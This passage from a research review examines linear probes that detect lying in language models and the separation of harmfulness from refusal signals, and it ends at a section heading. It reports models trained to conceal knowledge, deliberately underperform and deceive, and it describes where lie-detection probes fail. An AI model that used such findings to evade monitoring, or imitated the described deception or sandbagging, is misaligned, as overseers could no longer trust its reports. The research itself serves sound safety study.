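The best-known of these detectors comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They wanted to detect the intention to deceive, not just false sentences. Their method has five steps:

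1. Take a simple statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Enter it as the model's reply twice, once after a prompt to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and once after a prompt to pretend to be a dishonest one.
3. Record the residual stream at every token of the reply except the last five, so that the recording usually stops before the words that settle whether the statement is true.
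4. Train a linear probe to tell, from the activations alone, which of the two prompts the model had received.
5. To check a new reply, score each of its tokens, average the scores, and flag the reply if the average is above a threshold. The threshold is set so that the probe flags about 1% of ordinary replies.

The two replies in each pair are identical, so the probe can only tell them apart by how the instruction changes the activations, not by recognizing falsehoods. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues hoped these changes would resemble what happens when a model deceives somebody of its own accord, and to a surprising extent they did. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations, but the probe sometimes flagged honest replies.

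Some of the reported success also depended on how the threshold was set. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe and could match this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score of each reply. When they corrected it, the share of deceptive replies caught on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

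### Two thousand probes

The two sides of the training data differ only in the instruction, so a different instruction might produce a better probe. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested this with Google's Gemma-2-9B. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 57 pairs of prompts. Sixteen pairs each targeted one type of deception from a 1991 classification, such as white lies, bluffing, concealment or forgery. Seven were controls, on behaviours such as joking, and the other 34 reworded the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty.

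The researchers trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of prompts, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variance in how well the probes did, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. The prompts accounted for a similar share in Llama-3.3-70B, at 71.0%.

Natarajan and colleagues infer that instruction-pair probes detect the intention to deceive rather than what the model says. Their result shows that the choice of facts hardly matters. But the choice of prompts would matter most whether the probe had learned to detect an intention, a tone of voice or a tendency to disobey. The percentages also depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they tried only three layers of the model.

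They then tested the probes on ten sets of lies and honest replies. Some came from Liars' Bench, a benchmark that Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 replies from four open models, which produced the lies themselves. Others came from the MASK benchmark, which pressures models to lie. With the original honest and dishonest prompts, the mean AUROC was 0.689. The best single probe, which they chose using separate examples, reached 0.721. When they chose the best of the deception-type probes for each dataset, the mean rose to 0.797.

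Natarajan and colleagues conclude from the gap between 0.721 and 0.797 that deception is inherently heterogeneous. They advise organizations to decide which type of deception worries them most and to use a probe made for it. If they are right, "deception" would be a poor target for a single detector.

The gains varied widely between tests. On one test, in which a model had to convince the user of something false, the probe already scored 0.984 with the original prompts and reached only 0.985 with the best alternative. The largest gain was on a MASK dataset about facts the model knows, where the prompts about lying under pressure raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697. Reversing the original probe's ranking would have given 0.626, so most of that gain came from correcting the direction of the ranking.

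### Matched or lucky

The 0.797 average comes from picking the best of sixteen probes on each dataset after seeing how they did, which lets luck raise the average. Similarly, if sixteen people each toss a coin ten times, the luckiest will almost always get at least seven heads. The effect is larger on small datasets, and one of the ten datasets had only 54 replies.

Luck explains at most part of the gap. Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half at random, chose the best probe on one half and checked it on the other. The same probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. So different prompts do suit different datasets. This could be because the datasets contain different types of deception, or because they contain different accidental patterns, which would appear in both halves.

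To test whether probes work best on the type of deception they were made for, the researchers built sixteen new datasets, one for each type, by prompting the model to deceive in that way or not to. The probe made for a type ranked among the top three on that type in 8 of the 16 cases, compared with about three expected by chance, so the match is real but weak. In four cases, the matched probe did worse than the probe trained on the original honest and dishonest prompts. The test also favoured matching, because the model was instructed to deceive, as it was in training.

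Many probes scored highly on the datasets for evasion, hoaxes and forgery. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probes partly capture a shared signal of deceptive intent, and they leave open how much of the signal belongs to each type. The scores of six probes (evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick and white lie) had an average correlation of 0.85 with one another, which also suggests that they capture something shared.

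The groupings make little sense as types of deception. The prompt for forgery told the model to fabricate details or evidence to seem more credible, and the prompt for counterfeit told it to make up fake sources or evidence. These instructions are nearly the same, yet the forgery probe grouped with the one for white lies, while the counterfeit probe belonged to no group. The honest prompts paired with them differed more. One told the model to admit when it could not verify a claim, and the other told it to cite only sources that exist. A probe is trained on both prompts in a pair, so a small difference in the wording of the honest prompt might matter more than the type of lie.

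Cooney and colleagues trained probes on the more varied prompts and tested them on a broad set of lies from about 30 models. The median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, fell from 0.84 to 0.81. The new prompts improved results for some models and worsened them for others, even closely related ones. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.92 for Qwen3.6-27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 for Qwen3.5-27B. If the types of deception had stable signals of their own, a wider range of training prompts should have helped more consistently.

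### Probes that track obedience

One failure that Natarajan and colleagues describe suggests another explanation. They told the model to act as a spokesperson for Boeing and to protect the company even if that meant omitting information. An airline executive then asked whether Boeing had known about a software problem before two crashes of the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, but the original probe flagged the reply as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie, so it may have reacted to the model disobeying its instructions.

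A probe trained on this data could learn to treat disobedience as the sign of a lie. When the scripted reply is a true fact, it disobeys a prompt to be dishonest but obeys a prompt to be honest. Stopping the recording five tokens early may weaken this pattern, but a reply can start to look like a true fact well before its end.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such patterns in eight published probes. They gave three models, including Llama-3.3-70B, fifteen personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. They asked about 1,500 yes-or-no questions on which the persona and the facts disagree, for example whether the Earth goes round the Sun once a year. Each model answered once as the persona and once as an ordinary assistant. After human review this gave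 8,916 replies.

Most of the probes separated the false replies from the true ones fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 in Llama. But every false reply followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting the prompt. When the researchers put both replies after the persona prompt, the AUROC of the instruction-pair probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44. The probe from Cooney and colleagues, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

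The probes had trouble because of the persona prompt, under which the true reply is both less likely and out of character. Scripting the true replies does not explain this on its own. When von Klinski and colleagues entered both replies after the ordinary assistant prompt, so that the false ones were scripted instead, the two probes scored 0.82 and 0.99.

Three further tests separated these possible cues. Each one paired true and false answers to simple questions in such a way that an unwanted cue pointed the wrong way:

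- **Likelihood.** The model played a quiz in which wrong answers had earned points for many rounds, so that another wrong answer became far more likely than a right one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt said that the model was playing Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but left the model free to agree or disagree with her.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demanded an answer in square brackets. Asked for 7 + 6, the true reply was "(13)", in the wrong brackets, and the false one was "[11]", in the right ones.

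On the compliance test in Llama, seven of the eight probes ranked the obedient falsehoods as more truthful than the disobedient truths. The eighth, which its developers built from a single question, passed that test but got the persona-belief test completely backwards. The table gives the AUROCs for four of the published probes and a new one by von Klinski and colleagues.

| How the probe was trained | Persona replies, each after its own prompt | Both replies after the persona prompt | Likelihood reversed | Compliance reversed |
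|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| "Did you lie?" follow-up | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Plain and negated facts | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Plain and negated facts, plus forced wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The new probe, which Bürger helped develop, builds on the data that Bürger and colleagues used to solve the problem of negation. The main addition to the data is a set of questions paired with instructions to answer wrongly. For example, the prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers entered both "Yes" and "No" as replies and labelled "Yes" as honest, although it disobeys the prompt and the model is very unlikely to say it. Obedience and likelihood are then no longer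 correlated with truth, so the probe can't rely on them.

### What better training data fixed

To find out which change mattered, von Klinski and colleagues made the changes one at a time. They started with a probe that read the last token of statements with no chat around them. Its AUROC was 0.61 when both replies followed the persona prompt. Reading the activations at the marker that closes the text raised this to 0.90. Putting the statements into a chat made little further difference. Adding the forced wrong answers, on the same topics as before, raised the AUROC to 0.98 and the score on the compliance test from 0.11 to 1.00. The model, the kind of probe and the test were the same throughout.

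This is the best evidence that training data can make a probe look as if it had found a split. Someone who saw only the score of 0.61 might have concluded that the model represents a flat-earther's falsehood differently from a false statement about a city. The later scores show that one direction picks out both. The perfect compliance score is weaker evidence because, as the researchers point out, they designed the training data to remove that cue. The training data included no personas, so the improvement on personas is a fairer test.

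The new probe was not always the best. In Gemma-3-27B, when both replies followed the persona prompt, it scored 0.90, while the probe trained on honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt scored 0.93. The new probe did worst on fictional characters. Its AUROC for a wizard from the Harry Potter books was 0.69 in Gemma-3-27B. The researchers suggest that a model may have learned so much about fictional worlds that its facts about them are hard to separate from its facts about the real world.

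It is also debatable whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying. Cooney and colleagues warn that a role-playing prompt may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief, and its reply would then not be a lie by their definition. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid the question by measuring lies against what the ordinary assistant would say, because a user who reads the falsehood is misled either way. Someone could defend the older probes as right not to flag a character's sincere opinions, but that defence doesn't apply to the bracket test, which involves no character.

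The new probe also learned from truth labels, so it detects false statements about things the model knows. Many types of deception involve no false statement. In one prompt, Natarajan and colleagues told the model to mislead the user without lying, by answering a slightly different question. In others, they told it to be evasive or to leave things out. A probe for false statements should miss all of these, however good its training data. So lying could be a single kind even if deception is several kinds.

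### Lies that a model learned in training

All the lies discussed so far came from prompts. A model that deceived without being told to would be more worrying, and Cooney and colleagues tested whether detectors still work when the lying comes from training. They first compared four detectors on prompted lies from 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between capability and detection performance of 0.41 to 0.71.

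They then trained 13 models to hide something. Some, for example, treated every user as a woman but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Others deliberately made mistakes on mathematics questions in English. The models wrote out their reasoning before each reply, and the researchers kept only the lies for which the reasoning contradicted the reply. On these lies, the instruction-pair probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing, down from 0.85 on prompted lies. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Another language model that read the reasoning did best, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the lies were selected using that reasoning.

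The researchers retrained the probes for each model, so the drop can't come from using a probe on a model it wasn't trained on. They also tested the lies about gender in a model that was only prompted to tell them. The instruction-pair probe was at chance there too, so it fails on this type of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, so its drop probably came from the extra training.

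The training data does not explain both failures equally well. The instruction-pair probe was trained on statements of fact and tested on denials of knowledge, which may have been too different from its training examples. The "Did you lie?" probe was trained on prompted lies, and the models may have processed trained lies differently. If they did, a detector tested on one kind of lie may not work on the other. Cooney and colleagues suggest training detectors on many models with different hidden behaviours, which would show whether more varied examples prevent these failures.

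Poor scores may also come from wrong labels in the test. Cooney and colleagues studied seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to lie, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs their lies were supposed to contradict. They also checked one dataset from Liars' Bench, in which a model gives wrong answers to hazardous questions that it can answer correctly in other settings. An automated reviewer disagreed with the recorded correct answer for 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. A perfect lie detector would do badly on such a test, and a researcher who trusted the labels would conclude that these lies share no signal with other kinds.

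### Knowing the answer and playing a part

Nearly every detector that Liars' Bench tested failed on another of its datasets. In the lies, a model says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question although it has shown elsewhere that it does. The honest replies include denials by models that really don't know. A lie and an honest reply can therefore both read "I do not know the answer", so nobody could tell them apart from the text.

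Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, looked for two signals that might do it. The persona direction is the difference between a model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. They started from an earlier set of characters and added four who know an answer and deny it, along with six honest ones. For the knowledge direction, they had an AI assistant write 60 questions whose answers the model knows and 60 whose answers nobody could know, such as private details of real places. They inserted the same denial after every question and took the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets, so none of the examples was a lie that the model had produced itself.

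In Llama-3.3-70B, the persona direction had an average transfer score of 0.92 across the whole benchmark, compared with 0.73 for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others. Much of that advantage came from training each probe on only one dataset. When the hazardous denials were left out, a probe trained on all the other datasets together scored 0.915, and the persona direction scored 0.917. A direction from sycophantic characters, none of whom was deceptive, scored slightly higher, at 0.936. It is unclear whether this is because flattery and lying have something in common or because all these directions respond to a manner of speaking.

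In the test with hazardous denials, the persona direction made from the ten added characters was detecting the words "I do not know". It flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, but none of the honest replies that claimed to know. On replies with exactly the same text, the persona directions scored between 0.71 and 0.72, but about one in forty random directions scored above 0.73. The knowledge direction scored 0.79.

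Even here, part of the problem was the choice of layer. At layer 20, the layer the benchmark used, an ordinary instruction-pair probe got the hazardous denials backwards, with an AUROC of 0.11. At layer 40, the middle of the model, a probe trained the same way scored 0.94 on them and 0.78 on the identically worded replies, about level with the knowledge direction. Natarajan and colleagues found that the layer made little difference, but they compared only three layers in a smaller model.

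The knowledge direction is not yet well established. It worked on Mistral, scoring 0.84, but barely beat the random directions on Qwen. It failed on Gemma, though there were only 34 lies to test it on. The questions the model could answer also differed from the unanswerable ones in topic and form, and a classifier that saw only the text could tell them apart 95% of the time. The direction may therefore partly reflect what a question is about rather than what the model knows.

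### Parts of a lie or species of lying

If these two directions are what they seem to be, Al Zami and colleagues have found parts of lying rather than types of it. A model that falsely denies knowing something has to know the answer and also say that it doesn't. Knowing the answer is not a type of lie, since an honest model that answers correctly knows it too. An ordinary lie of this kind would need both signals together.

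The results only partly fit this. Where the wording was the same, adding the knowledge direction to the persona direction improved the score by 0.07. On the models trained to hide what they know about the user's gender, it raised the score by 0.29 in Llama but failed in Mistral. Over the whole benchmark, the addition made no difference in Llama, improved the result in Mistral and worsened it in Gemma. These results don't necessarily count against the idea that knowledge is part of every lie, because when the honest replies and the lies both concern facts that the model knows, knowledge is present in both and can't separate them, even if the lies depend on it.

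The other half of the analysis is weaker. If lying means knowing one thing and saying another, the second signal should be something like a choice to contradict what one knows. The persona direction does not isolate such a choice, because it responds to the wording of a denial whether the denial is true or false. In a steering experiment with 27 scenarios, adding the persona direction reduced how much the model disclosed of a fact it had a reason to hide, from 0.48 to 0.20 on a scale where 1 is full disclosure. But the steered replies also took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so the model may only have changed how it spoke. To show that knowledge and contradiction are parts of a single process, an experimenter would have to interfere with each separately and find that either change stops several types of lie.

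### Telling a bad probe from a false category

A probe that fails on a new type of lie is what we would expect if the probe had learned an accidental pattern, and also what we would expect if the two types had nothing in common. Testing more types of lie with the same probe doesn't help, because both explanations predict more failures. They come apart only if the researcher changes the training data and leaves everything else alone:

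1. Choose two types of lie in advance, such as lies on instruction and lies to please a user, and keep only the cases where a neutral question shows that the model knows better.
2. For each type, pair true and false replies to the same prompt, and arrange them so that the true reply is the obedient and likely one in only half of the pairs.
3. Train one probe on ordinary examples of the first type and another on the balanced pairs, using the same layer, the same kind of probe and the same number of examples.
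4. Test both on the second type, next to random directions and a classifier that reads only the text. Include honest mistakes and fiction, which neither probe should flag.
5. Train a further probe on balanced pairs of the second type, to check that there is a signal to find.

If the balanced probe transfers and the ordinary one does not, the ordinary probe failed because of its training data. If neither transfers but the probe trained on the second type works, the two types probably have different signals, at least in that layer. If no probe can detect the second type, we can't conclude anything about the category from the experiment, because the labels may be wrong or the signal may be elsewhere in the model.

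Success in this experiment would be more conclusive than failure, because researchers can balance only the patterns they have thought of. In Gemma-4-31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the likelihood, persona-belief and compliance tests, but it scored 0.17 when both replies followed the persona prompt. Some other pattern must have caused the low score, and von Klinski and colleagues do not know which one. A single failed transfer between balanced sets is therefore modest evidence of a split, and the evidence becomes stronger as researchers rule out more patterns.

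The work on personas comes closest to this experiment, since its last step changed only the training data. But it covered only one type of falsehood, plain statements that contradict known facts. Von Klinski and colleagues did not test their probe on Liars' Bench or on the sycophantic lies that Ying and colleagues' truth probes had missed. Both datasets already exist, and the probe needs little training data.

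## Separate signals for types of harm, and one signal for refusal

Researchers define harm by a list of topics, so the topics may have nothing in common inside a model except that its developers trained it to refuse them all. A probe trained to detect "harm" could therefore be detecting that a request is harmful, or only that the model is about to refuse it.

### The end of the request and the end of the prompt

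Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to distinguish harmfulness from refusal in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama2, Llama3 and Qwen2. Chat software adds a few marker tokens after a user's message to show that the message is over and a reply is due. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of the user's request and again at the last marker. The model has processed the whole request at both points, but it is about to start writing only at the second.

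Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so to separate the two signals, Zhao and colleagues looked at harmless requests that models refused and harmful ones that they accepted. Llama3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options", a term from financial trading. At the end of the request, the activations for these exceptions lay closer to those for other requests of the same kind, harmful or harmless. At the last marker after the request, they lay closer to those for requests that had met with the same response.

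The researchers then used difference in means to compute a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the last marker. In Llama2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Steering harmless requests along either direction made Llama3 refuse, so this test could not distinguish them. Refusal rates reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction.

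A second test could distinguish two separate signals from one signal measured at two strengths. After each request, the researchers asked the model whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request the right answer is "No", which is also a typical word of refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A single signal would not have opposite effects like these. The comparison was not quite even, because the refusal direction worked only when the researchers applied it to every token, including the markers, while they applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question.

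*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) also found, in 12 small models, that a signal for harm can survive the loss of refusal. A direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 ordinary prompts detected harmful ones with an average AUROC of 0.982. It did equally well, to within 0.003, in versions of the models that no longer refused.

The same study gives a reason not to rely on the low cosine. Llorente-Saguer recorded the same layer twice, first taking each activation's highest value across the prompt and then its value at the last token. The resulting harm directions were 73° apart, a cosine of about 0.3, yet each detected harmful prompts in the other's recordings with an AUROC of at least 0.91. So the question about harm is better evidence for two signals than the angle between them.

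### Stages of handling a request

Weapons and fraud are types of harm, and a request can concern one without the other. Refusal is a model's response to a request, so separating harmfulness from refusal does not split harm into types. To decline a request because it is harmful, a model needs both the harmfulness signal and the refusal signal.

Comparisons across layers are consistent with this. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B were most alike around layer 12 of 32 and close to perpendicular in the late layers. They report a similar structure in five model families. According to *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026), early layers detect harmfulness from the prompt's context, and a small set of neurons in the final layer then controls whether the model answers or refuses.

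Chua and colleagues also trained models so that the two signals would rise together on harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the average success rate of attacks to about a fifth of its original level. Linking the signals makes sense if they are two stages of one process and the first can fail to trigger the second, but not if they represent two types of harm, since a model should be able to tell a request about fraud from one about weapons.

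### Harm directions for each category

Zhao and colleagues also computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each category of CatQA, a set of harmful questions sorted by topic. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the same category's refusal direction. Harmfulness directions also varied by category in the other two models, though less in Llama2.

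The researchers tested whether the differences mattered by taking harmful requests from the hate, harassment and violence category and adding the question about harm. They then steered Qwen2 against one harmfulness direction at a time, which should change its answer from "Certainly" to "No".

| Direction that the researchers steered against | Share of "No" answers |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
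| Adult content | 100% |
| Average of all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

The paper calls these figures refusal rates because it counts "No" as a refusal word. But here "No" means the model classed a harmful request as harmless, so the figures measure changed judgements about harm. Each figure is also the best result from any layer. A direction's contribution depends on how often the model would have answered "No" without steering.

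The low figure for political campaigning suggests that "harm" covers signals with different effects. But the direction for adult content worked as well as the matching direction, so the signals do not closely follow the category labels. The table covers only one model and one category of request. Steering the model against the hate direction on requests about political campaigning would show whether the mismatch also holds in reverse.

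The refusal directions may be alike partly because refusals are worded alike. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 refusals of harmful requests from one benchmark began "I'm sorry, but I". If the refusal direction partly represents this opening, it will look similar for every category of harm, whatever the model represented earlier. Zhao and colleagues describe the direction as encoding mainly surface-level signals.

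*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 types of refusal, including refusals of requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities, and found a distinct direction for each. But steering with any of these directions produced the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing too much. The paper attributes this to a core of features shared by all the types, alongside other features that affect the style of the refusal.

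The shared refusal signal is a better candidate for a genus than the shared directions for sycophancy or truth, because steering towards any type of refusal changed the same behaviour. To qualify, it would still need to be absent when the model simply answers. Even if refusals do form a genus, that would not make harm a single kind, because models also refuse requests that are merely unclear.

### Fifty-five probes and one main direction

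Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, divided harm more finely, using the 55 subcategories of CatQA, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. They trained a linear probe for each subcategory on ten harmful prompts and ten ordinary prompts from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. They used attention-head outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, which gave slightly better results than the residual stream, and repeated the main analyses in Qwen2-7B.

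They then asked how many dimensions the 55 probe directions really needed. A standard method, singular value decomposition, finds the single direction that best accounts for a set of vectors, then the next best at right angles to it, and so on. It gives each a size s, and the share that the first accounts for is

share = s₁² / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₅₅²)

In every layer of Llama except the second-to-last, this share was at least 95%. If the probes were all equally long, a typical one would have a cosine of about 0.97 with the main direction, so the probes would barely distinguish the 55 harms. The probes in Qwen2 were also close to one-dimensional, but less so than Llama's.

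This seems to conflict with the cosine of 0.6 that Zhao and colleagues found with the same dataset, but the two studies used different components, tokens and methods, and mostly different models. The probes may also agree for a simpler reason. Each one learned to tell its harmful topic from ordinary prompts, apparently the same ten every time. All 55 probes could therefore have picked up any difference between those ten prompts and the CatQA questions, even one unrelated to harm. Llorente-Saguer noticed such a difference between Alpaca and AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests. Whether a prompt ended with a full stop was almost enough to tell the two apart, so he removed the final punctuation.

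The probes' performance on new data also counts against a general signal for harm. Shah and colleagues combined the 55 probes into one detector, which flagged a prompt if any probe did. The individual probes averaged 0.90 accuracy on held-out prompts of the same kind as their training prompts. The combined detector's accuracy was only 0.65 on HarmBench requests and school mathematics problems, even though mathematics problems should be easy to tell from requests for help with a crime.

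The researchers then projected out each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probes were also highly accurate, and their directions again lay mostly along one dimension, which accounted for at least 84% in every layer. So the prompts differed from ordinary ones in more than one shared way.

Steering against the main direction raised the share of safe replies to 100 harmful prompts from 89% to as much as 100%, though strong steering slightly reduced general ability. Projecting out the main direction gave 91%, as did projecting out all 55 directions. Each projection changed only about two replies in 100, so the two results would probably have matched even if the main direction didn't capture most of the set. Shah and colleagues take the match as a sign that it does.

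The steering result is also hard to reconcile with the one from Zhao and colleagues. Steering against their harmfulness directions made Qwen2 classify harmful requests as harmless, whereas steering against the main direction here made Llama's replies safer. The directions probably represent different things. Theirs may relate to recognizing a harmful request, and the one here may be closer to producing harmful text. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that models produce harmful responses by a mechanism common to different types of harm. If so, a model could represent types of harm separately when it reads a request and still use a shared mechanism when it writes a harmful response.

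### Ten categories in one activation

Howard and colleagues tested how well a linear readout could identify the type of harm in a prompt from a single activation. They recorded Qwen2.5-7B's activation at the last token of 10,583 harmful prompts from the safety dataset Aegis 2.0, and trained the readout to score each prompt for ten categories, including violence, privacy and illegal weapons. On 982 new prompts, the AUROC averaged 0.937 across the categories, ranging from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate. A readout trained on shuffled labels scored 0.497, about chance.

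The shuffled labels show that the readout was not just fitting noise, but it may have detected topics rather than types of harm. The average was already 0.903 after the model's first layer, when information from the rest of the prompt has had only one layer to reach the last token, so most of the separation probably comes from the words. A readout for ten harmless topics might do as well, because labelled topics are easy to separate.

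The result is equally compatible with harm being one kind. Howard and colleagues trained the readout only on harmful prompts, so anything common to all of them could not help it tell the categories apart. They also recorded the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found very similar refusal directions. That position therefore still contains information about the category, although the refusal directions hardly reflect it.

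Separating harm from topic requires harmful and harmless requests about the same thing. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) used 450 such pairs. For example, one request might be to deploy malware and the other to analyse it during an authorized investigation. In each of five models, Schwarz computed a harm direction from AdvBench and Alpaca. These directions separated AdvBench requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of at least 0.996, but on the main set of 70 pairs the AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860.

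The direction still tracked something besides topic, since the harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of the pairs. But the cut-off that worked on the broad data was almost useless on the pairs. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B, it flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests as harmful. Training a probe directly on matched pairs restored the distinction in the three models where Schwarz tried it. The models therefore did contain the information, but as with the lie detectors, a probe could separate the broad training examples without using it.

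### A split that no policy draws

Comparing categories of harm can only reveal splits between categories that people have already defined. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, compared languages instead. They translated the same harmful and harmless requests and, for each language, found the subspace (the set of directions) that probes used to detect harm. For the languages with the least training text, such as Yoruba and Zulu, this subspace was close to 90° from the English one.

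Policies treat a request for help with fraud as the same harm in Yoruba and in English. If different signatures were enough to make different kinds, translating the request would change what kind of harm it was. The signatures more likely differ between languages because the model learned the languages from different amounts and sorts of text. Signatures for different categories of harm could differ for a similar reason, since the texts about hacking and the texts about self-harm that a model learns from also have little in common.

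In Yoruba and Zulu, probes for harm came close to chance in the late layers, so an angle of 90° may mean that the model has no usable signal for harm in those languages rather than a separate one. In thousands of dimensions, a direction fitted to noise is nearly at right angles to almost any other. Ifebi and colleagues also recorded at the last marker token, where signals for harm and refusal may mix.

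Refusal carries over between languages more easily. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that a refusal direction from one language with safety training also works in others. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that directions carried over broadly from languages in which the model already refused reliably or fairly reliably, but not from languages in which it seldom refused. The single refusal signal therefore seems to depend partly on safety training having reached the language.

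### A genus of harm, or only an average

Harms might be varieties of one kind, each with its own direction but all sharing something that makes a request harmful. Three findings support this view. The cosines between the categories' directions are well above zero. Llorente-Saguer's single direction, fitted to AdvBench, also detected harmful requests from two other collections. In the matched pairs, harmful requests usually scored higher than harmless ones on the same topic.

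Alternatively, harm may be a group of unrelated topics that developers want to keep out of a chatbot's replies. CatQA includes tax planning and political campaigning, neither of which is harmful in the way that violence is. The direction for political campaigning changed Qwen2's judgements about hate and violence the least, as we would expect if these topics have little in common beyond being on the same list.

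Some of the cosine of 0.6 could come from measuring every category's direction from the same average of harmless prompts. If the activations for three unrelated topics lay at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the harmless prompts were all about one of them, the directions from that corner to the other two would be 60° apart. Their cosine would be 0.5 although the topics share nothing. Zhao and colleagues used varied harmless prompts, whose average would lie nearer the middle of the triangle, so unrelated topics should give a cosine between 0 and 0.5. Differences in format between the harmful and harmless prompts could raise it further. Computing the same cosines for harmless topics, such as cooking and football, would show how much of the 0.6 is due to harm.

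Zhao and colleagues built a harm detector from model activations and tested it on new categories of harm, using a moderation dataset with eight categories. In Qwen2, it caught 20% to 51% of the harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding a few examples from the category, about 50 in one case, raised this to between 83% and 95%. In Llama2, the detector caught at least 80% in almost every category without added examples. The researchers attribute this to the directions for different categories being more similar in Llama2. But on a separate set of real conversations, the Llama2 detector correctly cleared only 35% of the safe messages, so its high detection rates may come partly from flagging most messages rather than from a general signal for harm.

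Any set of directions has an average, so having an average harm direction doesn't show that the categories share a harm signal. If ten category directions of length 1 each have a cosine of 0.6 with every other, their average has a length of 0.8 and a cosine of 0.8 with each of them. That average would look like a general harm direction in most tests, even if the 0.6 came entirely from the shared starting point.

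The same arithmetic makes the 52% result less informative than it looks. Steering with this average moves the activations only 0.64 times as far (0.8 × 0.8) along a category's own direction as steering with that direction does. So the average could do worse than the matching direction because the categories differ, or only because it steers more weakly.

To test whether the types of harm belong to one broader kind, a researcher could build a direction for each category from harmful and harmless requests on the same topic, average all but one of them, and scale the average to the length of the omitted direction. If the average changed the model's judgement of harm in the omitted category as much as that category's own direction did, without changing its judgement of harmless requests on the same topic, the categories would share something that explains how the model treats them. If this worked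 only between closely related categories, as adult content seems to be with hate and violence, harm would be several smaller kinds. The average that gave 52% covered every category, including hate, harassment and violence, so that figure may overstate how much the other categories contribute.

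## The case that the answer depends on the component and the model

Zhao et al. and Shah et al. may disagree about types of harm partly because one team read the residual stream and the other read the outputs of attention heads. Each team could be right about the part it examined. If so, whether harm is a single kind depends on the part of the model, and perhaps on the model.

Suppose one clerk at a bank writes all the letters about loans and another writes all the letters about overdrafts, and each accepts some requests and refuses others. A loan refusal belongs with a loan acceptance if we sort the letters by author, but with an overdraft refusal if we sort them by decision. A manager needs the first sorting to plan for a clerk's holiday and the second to rewrite the bank's refusals. As Craver argued about mechanisms, the purpose helps decide which sorting to use, but who wrote each letter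 is still a matter of fact.

Each attention head writes a vector to the residual stream, so two behaviours can depend on the same heads writing in different directions, or on different heads writing in the same direction.

### The same heads for two tasks

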